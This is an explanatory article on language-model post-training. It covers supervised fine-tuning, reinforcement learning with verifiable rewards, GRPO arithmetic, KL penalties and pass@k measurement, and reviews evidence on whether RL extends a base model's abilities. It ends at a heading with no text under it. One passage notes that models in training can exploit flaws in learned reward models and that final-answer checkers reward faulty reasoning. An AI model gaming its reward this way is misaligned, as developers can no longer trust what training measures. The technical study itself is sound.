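# Whether reinforcement learning is limited by the base model, and whether supervised fine-tuning is a form of it: what post-training changes in a language model

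## How language models are trained after pretraining, and how their ability is measured

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining. In pretraining, the long first stage, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text across trillions of words. This produces a model that continues documents, which post-training turns into one that answers questions and works through problems. Developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability of supplied example answers. RL has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

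Two claims about these methods became prominent in 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL only makes a model more reliable at what its base model (the model as it was after pretraining) could already do. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argued in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) that SFT is mathematically a special case of RL. Both claims depend heavily on whether the training answers come from the model itself or an outside source.

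### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

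$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. RL researchers call $\pi$ the policy. For any prompt, the policy spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible answers. Nearly all of them get a tiny probability, but usually not zero, so the question of whether the model can solve a problem tends to become one of how often it does. Users can also change the probabilities without training, through a sampling setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

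*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows how post-training changes this distribution with a single prompt, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completes it with George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models give the correct name, and the visible difference is in the form of the answer.

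### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

SFT starts from pairs of a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y^*$. The loss, which training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

The probability of an answer is a product over tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely tokens contribute the most. The loss does not measure correctness, so SFT trains the model to reproduce the reference answer even when it is wrong. It also gives no credit for a different solution that is as good as a correct reference answer.

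The reference answers may come from people, but now they more often come from another model. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the older, technical sense, a small "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's full set of next-token probabilities. In everyday use, the word means SFT of a weaker model on text that a stronger one generated. The second sense matters for most of the debate.

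Distillation can improve a model a lot. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, the 8-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B-Base scores 60% on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, after SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger reasoning model.

### Reinforcement learning and the policy gradient

RL replaces the reference answer with a reward function $r(x,y)$, which gives a score to any answer at all. The aim is to maximise the average reward of the answers that the model itself produces:

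$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The awkward part is that $\theta$ determines which answers get drawn, and nobody can sum over all possible answers to see how the average would change. The standard way round this, which Lambert derives step by step in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. For one prompt:

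$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few. For each sampled answer, the trainer finds the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ also appears in the gradient of the SFT loss, and the second claim is based on this similarity.

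A gradient estimate from a few samples is noisy, so trainers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward. A baseline that does not depend on the answer does not change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, is how much better the answer did than the baseline. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

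For chat models, the reward usually comes from a second model, which developers train on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward because a program can check the answer, for example by running a set of tests on code. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, called this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Their programs checked final answers to mathematics problems and whether responses obeyed exact formatting instructions. They used roughly 30,000 prompts, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Most of the research on the first claim concerns RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0.

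A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A language model in training can also exploit flaws in a learned reward model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seen this happen during large-scale RL, so in *DeepSeek-R1* they did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

### One training step with GRPO

An older RL algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), computes advantages with the help of a second network, often about as large as the model in training, that predicts how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

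$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers one mathematics problem eight times and the checker marks two answers right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the right answers in proportion to 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the wrong answers in proportion to 0.58, regardless of which steps made the answer right or wrong.

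| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

The top and bottom rows matter most for what follows. When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the reward produces no update. (The formula then reads 0/0, which implementations treat as zero.) The same happens when all eight are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with $k$ right answers the update has the form

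$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients $\nabla \log \pi$ of the right and wrong answers. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $G = 8$, that is 66% at $p = 0.05$ and over 99% at $p = 0.001$. Using recorded success rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. Unanimous groups give no training signal, so the model learns almost nothing directly from a problem it almost never solves, though training on other problems may still change its chance of solving that one.

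Two common variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so training maximizes average accuracy and gives less relative weight to very hard and very easy problems than GRPO does. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since they provide no training signal, and samples replacements.

### The KL penalty

Many RL recipes add a term that holds the model near a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before the RL run:

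$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order of the two matters. If P splits 0.9 to 0.1 over two answers and Q splits 0.5 to 0.5, the divergence of P from Q is 0.37, and that of Q from P is 0.51. The RL penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so the penalty is large when the model puts high probability on answers to which the reference model gave little.

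The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and developers have been lowering it. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so their penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it near its starting point. By 2026 some developers had dropped the penalty altogether. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the same course, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes without it. This matters for the first claim because a strong penalty keeps a model near its reference by design, so a limit found under one may not apply to RL in general. Some other explanation is needed if the limit also appears without any penalty.

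### On-policy and off-policy learning

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just sampled itself, and off-policy when the answers came from elsewhere. Thinking Machines' article compares the two to ways of learning chess. On-policy RL is like playing games without a coach, where the positions come from your own play but you learn only whether you won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a beginner will seldom reach. If a student model makes an early mistake its teacher would never have made, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which can lead to more errors.

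In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is not sharp. Guo and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each batch. From the second batch onwards, the model being trained differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance weight, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, computed token by token in most implementations. Text that is twice as likely under the current model as under the old one counts double. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, which helps keep any single batch from changing the model too much.

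SFT can also be on-policy, as when a developer samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes the same model on them. The *DeepSeek-R1* recipe includes such a stage, alongside other data. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answer, and a teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The method's efficiency attracted developers. In the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines reprints, RL brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it from a similar starting point to 74.4% in 1,800.

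### Base models and starting models

Strictly, a "base model" has only been through pretraining, but this literature uses the term inconsistently. The starting model, which is the model an RL run begins with, may already have had a good deal of fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues trained both kinds. They produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 answers for each question. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over single attempts, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of that gain came in a jump at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum answer length. For DeepSeek-R1, they first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples in a readable, conversational style before starting RL. The *Tulu 3* team started RLVR from a model that had already been through both SFT and training on preferences.

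Yue and colleagues started from base models in their mathematics comparisons, but for code and problems with images they followed common practice and compared RL-trained models with fine-tuned starting models. One of their coding models, DeepCoder-14B, was trained from a distilled model, which had already learned from a teacher model. Finding that RL added nothing to that distilled model would not show that RL adds nothing to a base model.

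### Measuring ability with repeated samples

Ordinary accuracy measures how often a single answer is right, so it cannot distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it once in fifty tries. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The average of pass@k over a set of problems, called coverage, is the expected share of them that the model solves within $k$ attempts. Yue and colleagues treat coverage at large $k$, up to 1,024 samples, as the boundary of what a model can do.

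The metric comes from research on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it from earlier work and applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model that solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also worked out how to estimate it well. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and checking for a success gives a noisy result. Their method draws a larger number $n$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and asks what fraction of all possible sets of $k$ answers would contain at least one success:

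$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With $n = 10$ samples, $c = 1$ correct and $k = 5$, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them miss the correct one. The estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, which matches the even chance that the correct answer is among the five chosen.

A more obvious method would put the observed success rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. For example, suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and pass@2 is estimated from two samples. The obvious method gives 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two successes, with an expected value of 0.625. The combinatorial formula gives 0, 1 or 1, with an expected value of 0.75.

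Sampling settings also affect the score. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps only when there are many attempts.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@100. For example, if a test has two problems, model A might solve each with probability 0.05 per attempt, while model B solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Model B then has the higher average pass@1 (0.45 versus 0.05), but model A has the higher pass@100 (about 0.99 versus 0.50).

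| Samples per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

B is the better choice for a single answer because it is nine times as accurate, but A is better when there are at least 14 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer. Yue and colleagues found curves that cross like this when they compared real base models, which correspond to A, with their RL-trained versions, which correspond to B.

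## The evidence that reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do

Most of the evidence for the first claim goes back to a comparison that Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the selection committee called it a "critically important negative finding" (NeurIPS, 2025). If RL teaches a model to solve problems that its base model can't, the RL-trained model should still be ahead when both get hundreds of attempts at every problem. Yue and colleagues found that it usually ends up behind.

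### Models, tests and settings

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. The core set came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct answers. Its base models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and they were trained on problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models with strong scores on AIME 2024. They used six tests, including GSM8K, AIME 2024 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

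For code, they tested DeepCoder-14B and CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on 12,000 programming problems. For problems with images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions. In both cases they compared the results with those of a fine-tuned starting model, not a base model.

Each model answered at temperature 0.6, with each token sampled from only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Answers could run to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for DeepCoder. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on tests such as MATH500, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

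The base models got the same prompts as the RL-trained ones, without worked examples, and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. That hurts a base model's pass@1 much more than its pass@1,024, so some of the RL-trained models' lead at $k = 1$ probably comes from having learned the expected format.

### The crossing curves

The RL-trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at $k = 1$, and the base models overtook them too. The curves for code and for problems with images were similar.

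With enough attempts, a model can also get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Code provides another check, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

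### Six algorithms and longer training

The released models differ in both training data and algorithms, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. Each batch had 128 problems with eight sampled answers per problem, and they used no KL penalty. They tested the models on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which is further from the training data. The scores below are percentages.

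| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
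| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At step 150, GRPO had more than doubled pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems, but its pass@256 was 0.8 points below the base model's, or about seven problems out of 821. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On MATH500, all six algorithms did better than the base model by 0.2 to 1.2 points, though the base model's 96.2 left little room for improvement. On their project page, Yue and colleagues write that base models catch up with RL-trained ones "without exception", which fits the curves for the released models better than it fits these runs. At this stage of training, the table shows a large gain in pass@1 and almost no change in coverage.

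Coverage fell with longer training. By step 450, GRPO solved about 43 fewer test problems in 256 attempts than the base model did, and it had also fallen below the base model on MATH500. Over the 300 extra steps, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems but only from 25.1 to 28.3 on the test problems. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, 450 steps come to about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems, so much of the later training went into fitting problems the model had already trained on many times. Coverage might have fallen less with a larger and more varied training set, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

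Yue and colleagues also define a "sampling efficiency gap" as the base model's pass@256 minus the RL-trained model's pass@1. This is how far the trained model's single-attempt score falls below the base model's coverage, which they treat as a ceiling. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the gap ranges from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax according to the scores in the paper's table, though its text gives a range of 42.6 to 43.9. On MATH500, the gap is about 21 to 23 points. So even if RL can only make a model more reliable at what it could already do, all six algorithms fell well short of that limit, and none was much better than the rest.

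### Which problems each model solves

An RL-trained model could match its base model's coverage by solving some new problems and losing as many old ones, so Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19 of those and no others. For code, they list the results for one stretch of about 50 problems from the test LiveCodeBench. The RL-trained model, CodeR1-Zero, solved 20 of these. Its starting model solved all but one of those 20, plus four others.

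The changes in success rates on individual problems were consistent with these lists. On Minerva, RL raised the success rate on many problems from low values such as 10% or 20% to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved.

A finite number of attempts can't show that a model would never solve a problem. One apparent counterexample came from the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reported four AIME 2024 problems that its RL-trained model solved and the distilled model it started from did not, with 64 attempts each. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

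Whether this counts against RL depends on what "can do" means. If the RL-trained model solves that last problem about once in 64 attempts and the starting model about once in 5,120, then RL made a correct answer about 80 times more likely, which is close to a new ability for anyone who can't make thousands of attempts.

### The perplexity test

Two models can solve the same problem by different routes, so the lists leave open whether RL taught the model a new way of reasoning. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model $m$ predicts a given text well:

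$$\text{PPL}_m(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as unsure as about a coin toss. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 16 from its SimpleRL-Zoo version, and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The RL-trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which means they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to write.

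This is the weakest of the experiments. It uses only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%, even though the base model would produce it only once in 10,000 tries. The test shows that the RL-trained model's text is mostly ordinary text for the base model, but it can't rule out a few new and decisive steps.

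### Entropy, the KL penalty and larger groups

One possible explanation for the lost coverage is a drop in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy usually falls during RL, and a model whose answers are all alike gains little from extra attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy is only part of the explanation.

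The main runs had no KL penalty, so that isn't the explanation either. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because one might expect a penalty for moving away from the base model to protect its coverage.

Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training raised pass@128, though the base model still scored higher. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing both right and wrong answers in a group of eight, and an 81% chance in a group of 32, so the larger group provides a training signal on many more hard problems. Yue and colleagues could run only 220 steps of this training, and pass@1 was still rising when they stopped. They left open whether more RL of this kind would eventually overtake the base model.

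### A distilled model for comparison

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on long solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues compared it with the base model and with Oat-Zero-7B, which other researchers had trained from the same base with RL. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every $k$.

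This result makes it harder to attribute the difference to the metric, because pass@k at large $k$ can show an improvement when there is one. The source of the training answers is a likely reason for the difference, since the distilled model learned from text that its base model might almost never have produced. However, this isn't a controlled comparison of two training methods, because the distilled model learned from a far stronger model that had itself been through large-scale RL. The experiment also doesn't test whether RL gave that stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, abilities that its own base model lacked.

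### What Yue and colleagues do and don't claim

Yue and colleagues write in their abstract that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The NeurIPS committee put it more generally, writing that RLVR "optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution". Yue and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. Their conclusion is about current RLVR methods, and on their project page they deny claiming that RL can never take a model beyond the abilities of its base. They add that larger models and more training data might change the result, and that they were preparing to compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

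The paper by Yue and colleagues suggests that developers could keep scaling up RL, find better ways for a model to explore unfamiliar solutions, or let it act over many turns in an environment that responds to it. Current RLVR mostly grades a single answer instead of many turns. In their NeurIPS talk, they also suggested tool use and rewards for intermediate steps. They reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that the French company Mistral trained with RLVR, and said their conclusion held for that model too.

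### Later replications

Later studies found the same pattern in new settings. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports it for formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess is almost impossible. GRPO substantially raised scores for 1 to 16 attempts, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. The paper explains the shrinking gain arithmetically. Suppose RL multiplies a model's chance of a correct proof by 1.2. If the model already proved a theorem 5% of the time, it was almost certain to succeed within 512 attempts, so the increase makes almost no difference. If it proved the theorem 0.1% of the time, its chance of success within 512 attempts rises from 40% to 46%. To improve coverage at large $k$, RL therefore has to make rare correct answers more common, but ordinary GRPO mostly reinforces the ones that are already common.

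*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised pass@1 on MATH500 from 38.8% to 51.4% at temperature 1.0, while pass@16 stayed at 83.6%. Lowering the starting model's temperature to 0.6 raised its pass@1 to 51.5% without any training. At that temperature, RL added only four more points. Most of the gain at temperature 1.0 could therefore have come from lowering the temperature instead, at least for this small, already fine-tuned model.

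Even papers that try to extend what the base model can do tend to find that ordinary RLVR stays within its limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a better choice of training problems can extend a model's coverage, but its standard RLVR runs, included for comparison, showed limited gains at large $k$ and sometimes a lower pass@256 than the base model. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looks at single attempts and distinguishes solving new problems from finishing within the token budget or answering more reliably. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This test can still count problems the base model could already solve, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about two times in three. Even so, the paper concludes that RL only "rarely"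 extends what a model can reach.

The replication in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is weaker evidence. After 200 RL steps on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall means that 19 were solved instead of 20. The ten problems that the starting model never solved remained unsolved, which fits the claim, and Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result. But Verma calls the result decisive only for that setup. The run was also a poor example of RL, because it cut AIME accuracy from 0.458 to 0.222 in the long-reasoning mode that the starting model already had.

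### Are the crossings real?

Throughout the literature, small differences at large $k$ are a problem because they can arise by chance. Scores for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same sampled answers, so if the base model happens to do better on a few problems, its scores rise over a wide range of $k$. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, therefore set a stricter standard, requiring statistical evidence that the RL-trained model is ahead at some small $k$ and behind at some larger one, with both models tested on the same problems.

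Yang applied this to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with 128 attempts each. All four curves crossed visibly, between $k = 25$ and $k = 74$. Only the Qwen2.5-7B crossing met the standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the best-known curves are therefore weaker evidence than they look, though the crossings may still be real. Yang estimates that one similar comparison, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts, would detect a real loss only about a fifth of the time.

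A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so that few answers were cut off. All four RL-trained models started from distilled models.

| RL-trained model | Lead over starting model at $k = 1$ (points) | Lead at $k = 128$ (points) | Crossing meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
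| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The crossing occurs for some models but not all. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their starting model had solved at least once. Yang's figures imply that each also solved about a dozen problems that the starting model had missed every time. AceReason gained about 22 problems and lost 14. On 30 AIME problems, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model solved only problems that the base model also solved. That pattern doesn't hold here, although more attempts might have let the starting models solve some of the problems gained in training.

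The losses are also uneven across hard problems. The starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, 14 times in 128. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the 33 lost problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL nearly always finished their answers normally, and more than half the time they gave the same wrong answer, often one that the starting model had already favoured. Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine such problems. Even with the first 4,096 tokens supplied, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. RL had improved the model's results on most hard problems but made it persistently wrong on a few, and those few account for the crossing.

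Yang's own training runs are the strongest replication. The runs started from a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Yang tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest ones. Four versions of GRPO, with different group sizes and KL penalties, all fell behind the base model at around $k = 200$ and stayed behind. At $k = 4{,}096$ they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and one of the four crossings met the statistical standard. A fifth run used SFT on reference solutions to 1,405 problems from the same training pool. It raised pass@1 by about half as much as GRPO did, 12 points against 23, but it stayed ahead of the base model at every $k$ and solved 24 more problems at $k = 4{,}096$.

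## The theoretical argument for a limit, and where it stops

The usual explanation for these results is that RL can only reinforce answers a model already gives. People use that sentence for three different claims:

- The support claim: RL can't give any probability to an answer whose probability under the starting model is exactly zero. (A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero.)
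- The sampling claim: RL can't in practice find correct answers that are too rare to turn up during training.
- The subset claim: every problem that an RL-trained model solves is one that its base model also solves.

The support and sampling claims come from theory. The subset claim is about particular trained models, so only experiments can settle it. It doesn't follow from the other two claims, because training can happen to sample a correct answer that the base model gives about once in ten thousand attempts, and then make that answer common. The trained model will then solve a problem that its base model would probably miss in 1,024 attempts.

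### Why training depends on sampled successes

The policy gradient averages over the model's own samples, so a correct answer that the model never samples receives no reward, and no update directly raises its probability. Training therefore amplifies the correct answers that the model does sample.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the popular algorithms to one recipe: sample some prompts, have the model answer them, have an outside source label the answers, and fine-tune on the result. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, they write, "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint". If a person or a stronger model supplies the solution the model couldn't find, the training becomes partly off-policy and the argument no longer applies.

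They also show that the choice of algorithm makes less difference than it seems to. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. Each algorithm maximises some increasing function $h(p)$, averaged over problems. For the plain policy gradient, $h(p) = p$. For fine-tuning on correct samples only, it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The expected update on one problem is

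$$\nabla h(p) = h'(p)\, p\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ is correct}\right]$$

With $h(p) = p$, the factor in front is $p$, so a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 gets almost no weight. With the logarithm, the factor is 1, so problems that the model rarely solves would count as much as those it often solves. But getting a factor of 1 requires sampling until a correct answer appears, which takes 1,000 attempts on average for this problem. If the trainer stops at eight attempts, the factor drops to the chance of seeing at least one success, $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%.

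That chance grows each time the problem comes up in training. If it comes up 100 times, with eight attempts each time, the chance of at least one success is 55%. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, each problem came up about 29 times, which gives 21%. For a success rate of one in a million, even 100 times gives only 0.08%.

Many training problems are in this position at any one time. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run that sampled 16 answers per problem. All 16 were wrong for nearly 45% of problems early in training and for about 35% at the end.

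Once successes appear, amplification can be fast. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a toy problem, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The pretraining data mixes long worked solutions with immediate answers. A model pretrained on it learns to write correct long solutions but can only guess when it answers immediately. If 10% of its answers are long, its accuracy is 55%. Long answers are right twice as often as guesses, so each round of fine-tuning on only the correct answers would double the odds of a long one, raising the share of long answers from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. With enough rounds, sharpening alone would turn a model that mostly guesses into one that is nearly always right.

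### The theorem about exact zeros

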